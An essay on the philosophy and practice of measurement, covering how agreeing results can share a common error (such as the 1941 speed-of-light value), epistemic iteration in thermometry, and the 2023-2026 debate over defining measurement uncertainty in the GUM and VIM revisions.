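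Jalloh thinks Tal concedes too much by assuming that different instruments measure the same quantity. He proposes treating this as a hypothesis that dimensional analysis can test, by checking that both sides of a physical equation have the same dimensions, such as length or mass. Two instruments cannot be measuring the same quantity if, according to their models, one responds to a force and the other to a pressure. This check does not depend on the details of how either instrument works, so it provides some support from outside the circularity in Tal's account.

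Dimensional analysis is too coarse a check for the rod, however, because the distance at the rim and the distance at the centre are both lengths. Moving the light beam from the centre of the rod to its rim would be a better test. If the interferometer then gives about 1000.161 mm, the hollow end explains the gap and neither laboratory has to withdraw its result. If it still gives 1000.100 mm, the laboratories should go back to the thermometer, the magnet and the barometer.

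## Whether agreeing measurements can all be wrong

Suppose the two laboratories that measured the steel rod had bought thermometers from the same faulty batch, both reading 5.3 °C too low, and that the rod's true length at 20 °C is 1000.100 mm. The technician would have measured the rod at 31.3 °C and corrected for 26 °C. The second laboratory would have measured it at 25.3 °C, believing it was at 20 °C. Both laboratories would have agreed on 1000.161 mm, which is 0.061 mm too high.

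This is the main objection to judging measurements by coherence. Instruments that share a bias agree with one another, so their agreement cannot show that they are right. Write the result of instrument *i* as

*x*ᵢ = *τ* + *c* + *d*ᵢ,

where *τ* is the true value, *c* is an error common to all the instruments and *d*ᵢ is the instrument's own error. The difference between two results is *d*ᵢ − *d*ⱼ. The common error cancels, just as a scale's bias cancels when the cook compares repeated weighings. Averaging does not remove it either. As in Muller's formula for an uncertain correction, more instruments shrink only the part of the uncertainty that comes from their own independent errors.

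A hundred laboratories with the same faulty thermometer would all get the rod's length wrong by 0.061 mm. They would still pass Tal's robustness test if none had reason to doubt the thermometer.

### The speed of light in 1941

In the late 1920s, physicists were using many inconsistent values for the constants of nature. Raymond Birge, a physicist at Berkeley, began to compile recommended values, as Bokulich and Bocchi describe in *Kuhn’s ‘5th Law of Thermodynamics’*. For the speed of light, he chose 299,796 ± 4 km/s, from an experiment by Albert Michelson.

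Michelson measured the speed of light by reflecting it from a rotating mirror to a distant fixed mirror and back. The rotating mirror turned slightly before the light returned, which displaced the image of the source, and he calculated the speed from the displacement. In 1929 he began a more ambitious version near Laguna Beach, California. He died early in the work, and his collaborators Pease and Pearson finished it with almost 3,000 observations. Their value was 22 km/s lower than the one Birge had recommended.

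*Escape from Zanzibar* (Isaac 2022) reports that Anderson and Hüttel next used a different method, sending flickering light along two paths of different lengths and comparing the timing of the flicker on arrival. They got nearly the same value as Pease and Pearson. In 1941 Birge combined eight results into a new recommended value for the speed of light.

| Value | Speed of light (km/s) | Stated uncertainty (km/s) | Difference from today's value (km/s) |
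|---|---|---|---|
| Birge's recommendation, 1929 | 299,796 | 4 | +3.5 |
| Michelson, Pease and Pearson, 1935 | 299,774 | 6 | −18.5 |
| Anderson, 1937 | 299,771 | 15 | −21.5 |
| Hüttel, 1940 | 299,771 | 10 | −21.5 |
| Anderson, 1941 | 299,776 | 14 | −16.5 |
| Birge's recommendation, 1941 | 299,776 | 4 | −16.5 |
| Essen, 1947 | 299,793 | 9 | +0.5 |
| Bergstrand, 1949 | 299,796 | 2 | +3.5 |
| Aslakson, 1949 | 299,792.4 | 2.4 | −0.1 |
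| Bergstrand, 1950 | 299,792.7 | 0.25 | +0.2 |

The four experiments from 1935 to 1941 easily pass the test of metrological compatibility. No two of them differ by more than 5 km/s, which is less than a third of the uncertainty of that difference. Yet the value Birge recommended in 1941 was too low by four times its stated uncertainty. The value he had abandoned differs from today's value by no more than its own stated uncertainty.

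Some of the stated uncertainties were too small. Birge assigned an uncertainty of 6 km/s to the Laguna Beach experiment. He divided its observations into a sharply peaked "good" group and a flat "bad" one, and used only the spread of the good group. The spread of all the observations was 13.3 km/s, and today's value differs from the experiment's result by less than one and a half times that amount.

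Overconfidence does not explain why the results were so close to one another. In 1957, Birge noted that the eight results came from four completely different methods and agreed, on average, twice as well as their stated errors implied. He offered an explanation that, according to Bokulich and Bocchi, came from his colleague Ernest Lawrence: a new precision experiment has many faults at first, and the experimenter looks for them only until the result is close to the accepted value.

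Suppose an experimenter measures the speed of light as 299,740 km/s, using an apparatus with three faults that lower the result by 20, 15 and 17 km/s. Correcting the first two raises the result to 299,775 km/s, almost exactly the accepted value in 1941. The experimenter sees no reason to keep looking and never finds the third fault, so the result stays 17 km/s too low.

Physicists call this the bandwagon effect. Birge's explanation is a conjecture about what happened in several laboratories, and the close agreement supports it only indirectly. If it is right, the common error came from the experimenters' decisions about when to stop, and using four different kinds of apparatus did not prevent it.

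### Other constants and other fields

*Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 2002; first published in 1986) describes two constants besides the speed of light whose measured values later shifted. Physicists found out after 15 years that Robert Millikan's 1912 value for the charge of the electron was wrong by 0.6%, three times its standard deviation. He had relied on a faulty figure for the viscosity of air. The second constant describes how far certain particle decays violate a symmetry between matter and antimatter. Six measurements made before 1973 agreed reasonably well, but later, more accurate ones differed from their mean by about seven standard deviations, and nobody had found the cause in the experimental procedures.

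However, measurements often disagree by more than their stated uncertainties predict. Youden complained in *Systematic errors in physical constants* that the difference between two laboratories' values for a constant was almost always a large multiple of the errors they had estimated. Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, tested this on 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. He compared measurements of the same quantity in pairs and divided each difference by its uncertainty, as in the test of metrological compatibility. If the errors were normally distributed and the stated uncertainties were correct, 4.6% of pairs would differ by more than twice the uncertainty. In fact, 16% did in particle physics, 18% in medicine and 35% in comparisons between laboratories. Fewer than one pair in a million should differ by more than five times the uncertainty, but 12% did in the laboratory comparisons.

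In those comparisons, no laboratory knows the expected value or the other laboratories' results, so Bailey's figures show that stated uncertainties are often too small even when nobody has an accepted value to aim for. Particle physicists may agree better because they know what to expect, but the figures cannot establish this, because particle physicists and these laboratories measure different things with different equipment.

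### How radar exposed the mistake

During the Second World War, British and American operators located aircraft by timing radar signals between the aircraft and two ground stations. Converting the times into distances required the speed of light. Engineers on the British system, Oboe, found that the official speed caused consistent discrepancies, most of which disappeared when they used 299,787.6 km/s.

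Carl Aslakson found a similar discrepancy while trying to make the American system, Shoran, accurate enough for land surveys. According to Isaac, he first rechecked the devices and the calculations. As a last resort, he calculated the speed of light that would make the radar distances match those surveyors had measured on the ground, and got an average of 299,792.4 km/s. He then learned that Mary Jane Camplair's separate analysis for the Army Map Service implied 299,792.3 km/s.

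Camplair also confirmed that the discrepancy varied with distance, as it would if the speed of light were wrong. The 1941 value was too low by 55 parts in a million, which makes a radar distance of 100 km come out 5.5 m too short and one of 300 km 16.5 m too short. A fixed delay in the electronics would shift every distance by the same amount. However, the pattern does not rule out a mistake in the correction for air, which slows radio waves near the ground by about 300 parts in a million, because the resulting error would also grow with distance. Essen's experiment avoided this problem because he measured electromagnetic waves in a vacuum, inside a metal cylinder.

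Defenders of coherence can take this as support. Nobody compared the 1941 value with the true speed of light. Aslakson found that radar times, ground surveys and the official speed did not fit together, and he changed the speed because that made them fit. On this view, mistakes are always found through such inconsistencies.

Some of the physicists who compiled constants after Birge thought the same. DuMond, at Caltech, described the problem geometrically. Each unknown constant is a dimension of a space. An experiment usually measures some combination of constants, so its result is a surface in that space. With three unknowns, three surfaces may be enough to fix a point. Physicists usually have more than three, and the surfaces cross in a small region instead of at one point. If a new surface misses that region, something is wrong, though not necessarily with the new surface. In 1965 DuMond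 and his colleague Richard Cohen wrote that the consistency of the data is the only test available.

Isaac replies that Aslakson's search depended on actual distances on the globe, which mattered to people guiding aircraft, and not on fit with other theory. The reply isn't decisive, because a surveyed distance is also a measurement with its own models. But it identifies a weakness in the coherentist's defence, which is that results can go on agreeing for as long as nobody makes the measurement that would conflict with them. The 1941 value agreed with the best laboratory experiments of its time, and the search for coherence among those experiments had helped to entrench it. It came into question because people began sending signals over long distances for reasons unrelated to testing it.

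### How precise a claim has to be before it can fail

The new result also had to be precise. Essen's 1947 value was 17 km/s above Birge's, only 1.7 times the uncertainty of the difference, so the two were compatible by the usual standard. Bergstrand's 1949 value was 20 km/s above Birge's, or 4.5 times the uncertainty. Isaac argues from such cases that precision deserves more credit than philosophers give it, because experimenters can assess it with statistics alone, without a physical theory. He acknowledges that precision can also mislead. The apparent precision of the Laguna Beach experiment was one reason physicists trusted its value.

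If Birge had stated an uncertainty of 20 km/s in 1941, his range would have included today's value and been compatible with every later result in the table. Nobody would have had a clear sign that something was wrong. For this reason, Cohen and DuMond advised against widening uncertainties just to be safe.

Whether Birge's 4 km/s was a mistake depends on what an uncertainty means. Bokulich and Parker note in *Understanding Data Uncertainty* that scientists still use both the older conception of uncertainty, as possible error, and the GUM's, as a range of reasonable values. Birge's figure was too small as an estimate of possible error, but it could have been sound as a range of reasonable values, even though the value itself was far off.

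But Birge's figure is doubtful even on the second conception. Bokulich and Parker point out that scientists can sometimes tell that an unknown factor is probably affecting their results without knowing what it is. Birge knew of five measurements, made before 1907, that agreed with one another and averaged 299,873 km/s. The eight newer ones also agreed with one another, but averaged almost 100 km/s less. He did not believe the speed of light had changed, so he had good reason to think a whole group of consistent results could be wrong.

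Bokulich and Parker propose judging an uncertainty by whether it is adequate for its purpose. An error of 55 parts in a million matters to a surveyor measuring 300 km by radar, but not to someone explaining why lightning arrives before thunder. The stated uncertainty of 4 km/s was inadequate for the surveyor's purpose.

### Building a thermometer without a thermometer

The physicists who measured light already had good clocks and rulers, but the first people to measure temperature had no thermometer to start from. Hasok Chang, a philosopher of science, uses the history of temperature measurement to explain how measurement can improve without access to true values. *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism* (Isaac, 2019) summarizes his account.

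People first judged heat by touch. They noticed that fluids tend to expand when things feel hotter, and they built thermoscopes, which show whether one thing is hotter than another but have no numbers. A thermoscope gives more regular results than touch and can correct it. For example, a cave feels warmer in winter than in summer, but a thermoscope shows that it is warmer in summer. Numerical scales then let people compare temperatures across instruments. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. People build each stage on the one before to serve goals such as consistency and precision, and the new stage may correct the earlier one.

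A thermometer with evenly spaced marks is accurate only if the fluid rises by the same amount for every degree. For the first thermometer, checking this would require knowing the temperature in some other way, because, as the philosopher Bas van Fraassen puts it, "there is no thermometer to settle that question".

Thermometers filled with different fluids can give very different readings. Modern figures for the density of water imply that a water thermometer with even marks from freezing to boiling would show less than 30 degrees when a mercury thermometer shows 50. Its column would fall at first, because water contracts as it warms from 0 to 4 °C. Two different temperatures would then give the same reading, which is a good reason to reject water but does not show that mercury rises evenly.

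Philosophers use the term "coordination" for the task of linking a quantity to the procedures that measure it. Van Fraassen argues that people work out what temperature is and how to measure it together, and that nobody can compare the two from outside. Chang goes further, arguing that scientific progress "cannot mean closer approach to the truth". In his view, later thermometers are better by standards people already accepted, such as agreement between thermometers.

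### "Wrong all along" and "later revised"

A revised value is not always a wrong one. In 1941 Birge replaced his 1929 value for the speed of light, 299,796 km/s, with a worse one. If Chang is right, though, saying that the 1941 value was wrong all along might mean only that physicists later revised it. On that reading, 299,796 km/s would have become wrong in 1941 and nearly right again by 1950.

A coherentist could say instead that a value is wrong if it would not survive unlimited further inquiry. This resembles the view of the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, and Bokulich and Bocchi find a similar outlook in Birge, who thought the search for better constants never ends. This definition gives the right result for the 1929 value, but it does not explain why further inquiry would settle near 299,792 km/s and not near 299,776.

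Wartime radar distances calculated with the official speed came out too short years before anyone withdrew that speed. This suggests that the official speed was already too low, since the later revision cannot have caused the earlier discrepancies.

The 1941 value for the speed of light was already wrong before physicists fixed the speed by definition. Since 1983 they have defined the metre so that light travels at exactly 299,792,458 m/s. Beauchemin and Staley (2026), in *Uncertainty*, trace that number to a measurement with an uncertainty of 1.1 m/s, which agreed with results from other laboratories. The error in the 1941 value was about 15,000 times that uncertainty.

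Grégis (2019), in *Assessing accuracy in measurement*, recommends thinking of accuracy as something science achieves gradually by correcting errors. This describes well how physicists discovered the mistake, and it is compatible with the mistake having existed before they discovered it.

### Stable values and definite values

The speed of light is an easy case for realists, because a constant of nature is the one kind of quantity for which even the VIM3 accepts a single true value. Isaac defends realism about measured values more generally. Early in the twentieth century, physicists measured Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance, in several unrelated ways. Jean Perrin inferred it from the jittering of small grains in a fluid. Millikan measured the charge of one electron with oil drops, then divided the known charge of a standard amount of electrons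 by that figure. Others calculated the constant from the radiation of hot bodies or the blue of the sky. All these methods assume that matter consists of particles, so their agreement is not independent evidence that it does. But they gave similar numbers even though none of them assumes how many particles there are.

People also have less freedom to make results agree when the results are numbers. Astronomers can change whether Pluto is a planet by redrawing a category, but nobody can decide that 299,776 is almost the same as 299,792. Repeated measurements come closer together only if something in the world is stable enough. Physicists knew Avogadro's constant to two or three significant figures at first, to four by 1911 and to at least nine by 2014. Isaac concludes that successful measurement reveals stable points in the world and the distances between them, whatever people believe about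 the underlying nature of those points.

Many realists would say that a real quantity is the best explanation of such convergence. Isaac denies that he is making that inference, and he calls the evidence "incontrovertible". Measurements of the speed of light make this hard to accept. The results of several methods had converged by 1941, and a physicist who inferred a stable point within 4 km/s of 299,776 would have been wrong. To rule out such cases, a realist has to compare explanations and argue that the results agree because of the quantity, not because of something else the experimenters had in common. That comparison still favours realism about Avogadro's constant, where the agreement has survived a roughly millionfold gain in precision.

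Teller denies that quantities such as the velocity of sound in air have definite values, so he rejects the assumption that the results converge on one. He considers the accuracy of a measurement itself an idealization.

This affects small errors more than large ones. Sound travels at about 340 m/s in dry air at 15 °C and 346 m/s at 25 °C. If someone asks for the speed of sound at room temperature without giving more detail, there is no fact about whether 342 or 344 m/s is correct. A result of 400 m/s is wrong on any reasonable reading of the question. Teller and a realist can therefore agree that matching results are all wrong if their common error is larger than the vagueness of the question. They disagree about whether a more precise true value exists.

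### The shape of the earth

Ohnesorge (2022), in *The Epistemic Privilege of Measurement*, describes a case in which scientists reached agreement without a shared theory, which might seem necessary for knowing that they were measuring the same thing. In the 1670s Jean Richer found that a pendulum clock set in Paris lost two and a half minutes a day in Cayenne, near the equator. The pendulum swung more slowly there because gravity was about 0.35% weaker, which suggested that the earth is not a perfect sphere.

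Isaac Newton held that all particles of matter attract one another, and calculated from this that a rotating fluid earth would be flattened at the poles by 1 part in 230. Christiaan Huygens thought universal attraction absurd and calculated 1 part in 578 from a different law of gravity. As evidence, he cited a voyage from the Cape of Good Hope to the Netherlands, on which pendulum clocks corrected using his theory had given the longitude to within 5 or 6 nautical miles.

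Giovanni Domenico Cassini and his son Jacques distrusted all such theories and surveyed a north–south line through France. On a flattened earth, the ground curves less towards the poles, so a degree of latitude should get longer towards the north. They found 57,057 toises per degree in the south and 56,960 in the north (a toise is just under two metres). By their measurements, the earth was elongated at the poles by about 1 part in 95.

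The earth is flattened by about 1 part in 298, so all three answers were wrong, and the Cassinis' was wrong even in direction. Yet the participants criticized one another's measurements effectively. Huygens attributed earlier pendulum results to swings that were too wide, and Newton corrected Richer's result for the pendulum's expansion in the heat. John Desaguliers pointed out that the Cassinis had compared neighbouring stretches of the line, whose lengths per degree should hardly differ, and that their levelling errors could exceed the 97 toises they had found. By modern measurements, a degree of latitude in France lengthens by only about 10 toises for each degree farther north.

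Ohnesorge concludes that two commitments were enough for this debate: measurements under the same conditions should give the same outcome, and any difference in outcome between conditions should either follow a law or come from a disturbance. People who accept both can treat a discrepancy as an error before they agree on a theory. But they may not be able to tell whose error it is. In the 1720s, both sides had a plausible account of the other's mistakes.

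The case also shows how easily people can achieve coherence. The French scholar Jean-Jacques de Mairan wanted to reconcile the pendulum results with the Cassinis' elongated earth, so he chose a law of attraction that made both come out right, and argued that no other account was consistent with both. His system was coherent but mistaken, and the fit was not evidence about the earth's shape because he had selected the law to produce it. In the 1730s and 1740s, French expeditions measured the length of a degree of latitude in Lapland and near the equator, where the rival shapes implied large differences in opposite directions, and found that the earth is flattened.

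### When agreement counts as evidence

Measurements rarely agree closely by chance. Suppose four independent experiments were each equally likely to give any result within a range of 50 km/s. The chance that all four results would fall within 5 km/s of each other is 4(0.1)³ − 3(0.1)⁴, or about 1 in 270. If they do, the agreement probably has a common cause, which could be either the actual speed of light or the influence of its accepted value on the experimenters.

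One way to keep the accepted value from influencing an analysis is to hide the result from the people doing it. In an experiment at Fermilab on the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, an outsider secretly changed the rate of the clock that timed the data by a small amount. As Isaac reports, six groups then analyzed the data, each with a further hidden shift of its own. They removed their own shifts only after they had finished, and the clock's shift only after they had compared results and decided to publish, so none of them could stop when the answer looked right. The result, published in 2021, differed from the theoretical prediction by 4.2 standard deviations, but it agrees with the prediction as theorists revised it in 2025. Correcting the result until it matched the old prediction would have spoiled a good measurement.

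Expectations can also help experimenters find faults. In 2011 the OPERA experiment in Italy measured neutrinos from Geneva arriving 60.7 nanoseconds earlier than light would have. The stated uncertainties were 6.9 nanoseconds for random effects and 7.4 for systematic ones, so the result was six times the combined uncertainty. Almost no physicist believed it, because it contradicted relativity, and that was a good reason to search for a fault. Bokulich and Parker describe how the team eventually found a badly connected optical cable and a drifting clock. But if a loose cable had produced the expected arrival time, nobody would have searched for it. Hiding the result makes experimenters search equally hard for faults whether or not it matches their expectations.

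Agreement is also more informative when the measurements share few sources of error, which using more instruments does not guarantee. At LEP, a particle collider near Geneva, four separate detectors measured the mass of a particle called the Z boson, but all four depended on the energy of the same beam. According to Bailey, nobody thought about the local railway during the first five years. Better monitoring then revealed odd variations in the collider's magnetic field, caused by current that leaked from the electric trains and flowed along the beam pipe. Comparing the four detectors' results could not have exposed an error in the beam energy. Two AI benchmarks that take their questions from the same websites could similarly share a bias.

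Using methods based on different physical principles helps because they usually have different errors. Hippolyte Fizeau timed light with a toothed wheel in 1849 partly to avoid the assumptions about the solar system behind earlier values. Marie Alfred Cornu repeated the experiment in 1876 and, as Beauchemin and Staley note, spent about 75 pages on errors in the method. He reported 300,400 km/s with an uncertainty of 300 km/s, but his value was too high by twice that uncertainty. Checking one method carefully does not replace using a second. More oil-drop experiments with the same figure for the viscosity of air would have repeated Millikan's error in the electron's charge. Measurements with X-rays and crystals exposed the error because they did not depend on viscosity.

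Agreement also counts as evidence only if it could have failed. De Mairan's could not have, and measurements of the speed of light would have been almost bound to agree if their uncertainties had been very wide. When physicists calibrate gauges against one another, as in the high-pressure research that Jalloh studies, the gauges are bound to agree at the pressures used for calibration. Their agreement starts to count as evidence at other pressures.

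No set of measurements meets these conditions completely. Bailey notes that scientists cannot change all the apparatus, methods, theory and researchers between measurements. They can rule out a shared thermometer, viscosity figure or accepted value as the reason results agree, but only for the common causes they have thought to vary.

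## The dispute over the true value in the GUM and VIM revisions, 2023 to 2026

Since 1993, the GUM had defined measurement uncertainty using only the values people attribute to a measurand. That definition seems to leave something out if every laboratory can agree on a wrong value. In 2023 the JCGM published a new introduction to the guide. Clause 3.4 of OIML's edition for legal metrology, *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), defines measurement uncertainty as the "doubt about the true value of the measurand" that remains after a measurement. Clause 3.2 describes measurement as a process that estimates the true value of a property.

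The new introduction did not replace the main text of 1993, so the JCGM now has two definitions of uncertainty. The introduction relies on both, because clause 2.1 refers readers to the VIM3's entry on uncertainty. That entry follows the 1993 guide and defines uncertainty as a parameter, such as a standard deviation.

Working Group 1 maintains the GUM and Working Group 2 maintains the VIM. Working Group 1 began discussing a new definition in 2021 and wanted it in the fourth edition of the VIM (VIM4), but several members of Working Group 2 objected.

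Possolo (2025), in *Measurement uncertainty redefined*, traces the wording to a beginner's guide that Stephanie Bell wrote for Britain's National Physical Laboratory in 1999. Antonio Possolo, a statistician at NIST, published his own version in *Simple Guide for Evaluating and Expressing the Uncertainty of NIST Measurement Results* (2015), and NIST adopted it. In a second sentence, he added that a probability distribution fully describes the doubt.

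### The case for "doubt"

In a July 2025 talk, Walter Bich, who convened the working group on the GUM, gave two reasons for the change. The first is that the older definition of measurement uncertainty is too close to the definition of standard uncertainty. The technician reported the steel rod's length with a standard uncertainty of 0.013 mm. Under the older definition, that number is itself the measurement uncertainty, so there is no separate term for what the number expresses. Yet the VIM3 defines standard uncertainty as measurement uncertainty expressed as a standard deviation, which implies that the two are distinct.

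The vocabulary group's replies to comments support Bich on this point. In JCGM's *Template for comments and convener's observations* (2023), a commenter proposes defining uncertainty as a range that should contain the true value. The group rejected the proposal because a standard uncertainty is a standard deviation, not a range. That would justify rejecting a definition of *standard* uncertainty, but the proposal was about uncertainty in general.

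Bich's second reason is that many newer measurements do not produce a single number with a single spread. A surveyor who fixes a point on a map estimates two quantities, its distance east and its distance north. The errors in the two may be correlated, so describing them takes a table of variances and covariances. Results that are categories are even harder to describe with a spread. A birdwatcher may be 90% sure that a bird is a willow warbler and 10% sure that it is a chiffchaff, but this uncertainty has no standard deviation. Bich suggests that the new definition would extend easily to such cases, including classification by AI systems.

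A standard deviation can be misleading even for a single quantity. Possolo and Bodnar point out in *Redefining Standard Measurement Uncertainty* that its meaning depends on the shape of the distribution. The probability of being within one standard deviation of the estimate is about 68% for a normal distribution, but only 58% if every value between two limits is equally probable. Other distributions can make the standard deviation more misleading. Suppose a cook is 97% sure that a bag holds 500 g of flour and sees a 3% chance that someone has already taken out 100 g. The standard deviation is 17 g, although the cook is nearly certain of the mass.

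Bich also assured laboratories that nothing would change for them. They would keep reporting quantities such as standard uncertainties and coverage intervals, with their existing definitions.

### What the webinar's audience thought

Bich gave his talk at a webinar that the JCGM organized on 2 July 2025 to present the definition and gauge opinion. The proposed definition of uncertainty, "doubt about the value of the measurand that remains after making a measurement", differed from the 2023 wording only in omitting the word "true".

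BIPM's *Webinar explores future definition of 'measurement uncertainty'* (2025) reports more than 2,000 participants across Zoom, YouTube and LinkedIn. The minutes of the JCGM's next annual meeting, *28th Meeting* (2026), report more than 900 attendees, about 450 of whom answered two questions. Two thirds favoured including the new definition in the VIM4, and half said they needed more justification for the change before they could form an opinion.

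If both fractions refer to the same 450 people, at least 75 of them (a sixth) supported the definition but also said they needed more justification to form an opinion on it. At most half can have both supported it and felt they knew enough to judge it. The minutes suggest that the questions may have confused some people. The chair had said at the start that this was not a formal vote, and the result would have been a weak basis for one.

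A significant number of members of the vocabulary group thought that the webinar had not presented all sides evenly. Six members of the group set out their objections that December. In *What is measurement uncertainty?*, Mari, Brown and colleagues (2025) start from the premise that people decide how to define measurement uncertainty rather than discover its real meaning. They argue that anyone who wants to replace a definition that has served for thirty years should therefore explain why. They also object that the new definition makes uncertainty psychological, ties it to a generally unknown true value, and excludes measurands that have no unique value.

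### Whether uncertainty is a state of mind

An uncertainty budget is a table of contributions to the uncertainty, like the one for the steel rod. Mari and colleagues ask whether any metrologist would want to write one as a list of doubts instead of a list of standard deviations.

Bich accepts the description behind this charge. He calls uncertainty a subjective state of mind and cites a 1961 Oxford dictionary that defines "doubt" and "uncertainty" in terms of each other. Clause 2.2.1 of the GUM also supports him, since it gives "doubt" as the meaning of the word "uncertainty". The 1993 drafters used the word both for the doubt and for the numbers that express it, but their formal definition covers only the numbers. Mari and colleagues reply that even if evaluating an uncertainty involves a degree of belief, the uncertainty need not itself be one.

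The joke about the psychologist is a weak objection, because nobody proposed replacing the standard deviations in an uncertainty budget. A more serious problem is that people can have too little doubt. A cook who has never checked the kitchen scale may feel certain that the flour has a mass of 505 g. Read literally, the new definition implies that this cook's measurement has no uncertainty. The 1993 definition avoids this problem because it refers to values that people could *reasonably* attribute to the measurand. The VIM3 had already dropped that word, but it still referred to the information used. Expressing the doubt as a probability distribution does not help, since the cook could assign a probability of 100% to 505 g without breaking any rule of probability. "Reasonable doubt" would be a better definition, except that the phrase already has a legal meaning.

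Possolo discusses the more practical worry that words like "doubt" could make measurement look unreliable, particularly in laboratory medicine. A patient may not be reassured by a blood test result that comes with a statement of the laboratory's doubt. But "uncertainty" has the same drawback, and laboratories have used that word for decades.

Mari and colleagues are right to reject the claim, made during the webinar, that the new definition generalizes the old one, because a standard deviation is not a kind of doubt. Generalizing "parameter" requires a wider class that includes parameters. They propose "mathematical entity", which would cover the surveyor's table of variances and the birdwatcher's two probabilities.

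With this proposal they concede much of what Bich wanted. They agree that "parameter" is too narrow, although their working group rejected that complaint in 2023, when commenters from ISO and the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry raised it. One of their two suggested definitions describes measurement uncertainty as a mathematical entity that conveys information about the doubt over the validity of the measured value. Both sides therefore recognize a doubt and a mathematical description of it, but disagree about which to call "measurement uncertainty". The choice would barely affect a laboratory's work.

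### Whether the doubt is about a true value

The technician chose the measured value, 1000.161 mm, and wrote it down, so it is known, but nobody knows the rod's true length. Mari and colleagues object that the new definition moves the doubt from the measured value to the true length. They read the 1993 definition as concerning only the measured value, so people can use it whether or not they believe in true values.

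This criticism still applies to the webinar wording, which leaves out the word "true". In a note to that definition, the JCGM explains that it omitted the word because it is redundant, the same argument made in the 1993 GUM. If the value of a measurand is the same as its true value, the doubt is still about the true value.

But the doubt, as Bich puts it, is about the measurand, given the estimate, and not about the estimate. The technician has no doubt about having reported 1000.161 mm. So it is odd to object that people do not know the value they are in doubt about.

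Mari and colleagues would say the doubt is about the estimate's *validity*. They say validity could mean that the measured value is a true value, that it properly conveys the information acquired in the measurement, or that nobody made a mistake in obtaining and recording it. They regard this openness as a strength because people with different backgrounds can each choose an interpretation.

The stuck thermometer, which made the technician's reported length 0.046 mm too great, shows the drawback. The report was valid in the sense that it properly conveyed the information the technician had acquired. The technician also read the thermometer and recorded the reading correctly. Whether relying on a faulty thermometer counts as a mistake is debatable. The report's only clear failure is that it doesn't give a true value, and this failure is the one that matters to a customer who has to fit the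 rod into a machine.

The argument for neutrality is stronger than the argument from unknowability. Mari and colleagues argue only that a vocabulary should not require its users to decide whether true values exist. They do not deny that true values exist, and Mari has defended them elsewhere with Giordani. Comments on the first draft of the VIM4 show how much those users disagree. A commenter from the international body for laboratory accreditation wanted "essentially unique true value" deleted from a note, arguing that nobody considers true values for any physical quantity except perhaps the constants that define the units. A French commenter wanted the whole note removed, objecting that the two working groups interpreted uncertainty differently depending on whether they accepted true values, and that readers would find this hard to follow.

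The vocabulary group took a side at that stage. When another commenter suggested interpreting uncertainty as doubt about which measured value to choose, the group replied that uncertainty relates to doubt about a true value. Two years later, six of its members criticized a very similar view.

I think Bich better explains what people are uncertain about, but Mari and colleagues have a fair case for leaving true values out of an official definition. These positions are compatible because a committee can omit true values when its members disagree about them, even if referring to true values best explains why people state an uncertainty at all.

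### Measurands without a unique value

The phrase "*the* true value" implies that there is only one. Mari and colleagues argue that most everyday measurands have no single true value because they have some definitional uncertainty. The sheet whose thickness ranged from 1.98 to 2.02 mm at five spots, for example, has no single thickness for the technician to be in doubt about.

Bich acknowledges that uniqueness is controversial, but points out that true values are unique in estimation theory, the branch of statistics on which data analysis relies. He also cites clause 1.2 of the GUM, which covers phenomena that can be represented only as a distribution of values. The measurands are then the quantities that describe the distribution. For the sheet, these could be the mean and standard deviation of the thickness across the surface, each of which has a single value.

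For a measurement at one spot, this gives the same uncertainty as the older approach. A technician who reports 1.99 mm as the thickness of the sheet includes the standard deviation of the thicknesses, about 0.016 mm, as definitional uncertainty. If the technician instead reports it as an estimate of the average thickness, they include the same 0.016 mm because the spot may be thicker or thinner than average.

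The approaches give different uncertainties when the technician takes more measurements. With a good micrometer, the technician could measure all five spots and determine their average to within about 0.001 mm. The uncertainty of "the thickness of the sheet" would still be about 0.016 mm, because the sheet is just as uneven as before. Redefining the measurand as the average works only if the average answers the customer's question, as it does for a customer who wants to calculate the sheet's weight. A customer who has to slide the sheet into a slot 2.01 mm wide would be misled by a report of 2.000 mm with an uncertainty of 0.001 mm, because the sheet will jam where it is 2.02 mm thick.

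The sheet also raises a problem that Mari and colleagues do not press. A technician who knows the thickness at every spot has no doubt left about the sheet, yet the definitional uncertainty remains. If measurement uncertainty is doubt, its minimum here should be zero. A defender of that view could say that the technician is still unsure which thickness the customer meant, but that is doubt about the customer's request rather than about the sheet.

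This is therefore the most serious of the three objections, though it matters little in a calibration laboratory, where definitional uncertainty is usually negligible. It is also the easiest to answer, by replacing "the true value" with "a true value". The vocabulary group had already done this in a note to its 2023 draft, which the BIPM published for comment. The draft's definition of measurement uncertainty still referred to a parameter, but according to the note, one can interpret measurement uncertainty as doubt about *a* true value.

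### A vote on the older definition

Before the webinar, the JCGM had announced that the two working groups had reached a consensus on the new definition, and the BIPM said in a news item that it would appear in the next draft of the VIM4. According to the minutes of January 2026, however, the groups had agreed on ten entries related to uncertainty but not on the definition of uncertainty itself. The vocabulary group was concerned that such a radical change might not be accepted. Efforts to give metrologists more information after the webinar went slowly, so the group kept the older definition by default to finish the draft.

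The group had earlier worried that including the new definition would provoke a hostile reaction, and by January it also worried that leaving it out would. The committee nevertheless decided to put the draft, which would replace the 2008 edition, to a vote of its eight member organizations, with a six-month deadline. Voters could suggest editorial changes, but the committee would save substantive technical comments for a later edition. Anyone who still wanted "doubt" in the vocabulary would have to vote against the whole document or wait for the fifth edition.

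ISO and IEC, two of the eight member organizations, held their ballot on the vocabulary from 21 April to 14 July 2026 and listed it as not published while the ballot was open. It is unclear whether the member organizations have since approved the vocabulary. The JCGM next meets on 22 January 2027.

If they approve it as drafted, the GUM's introduction and the VIM will continue to define uncertainty differently. The introduction's definition may well reach more people. In 2025, readers downloaded the introduction 11,241 times from the website of the International Organization of Legal Metrology, compared with 4,895 times for the older guide and 2,619 for the VIM3.

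### Error and accuracy relative to a reference value

The drafters had more success with the definition of error. The VIM4 draft largely keeps VIM3's definition, a measured value minus a reference value, with true values as a special case of reference values. According to the draft's introduction, this wording is meant to accommodate different views about true values.

The larger change is to the definition of accuracy, which is closeness to a true value in the VIM3 and closeness to a reference value in the draft. A manufacturer who tests a scale against certified weights can therefore state its accuracy in grams without claiming to know any true value. The notes in the 2023 draft distinguish an instrument's accuracy from the accuracy of a particular result. If a cook reports that some flour has a mass of 500 g, the reference is the flour's true mass. Nobody knows that mass, so the cook has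 to estimate how close 500 g is to it.

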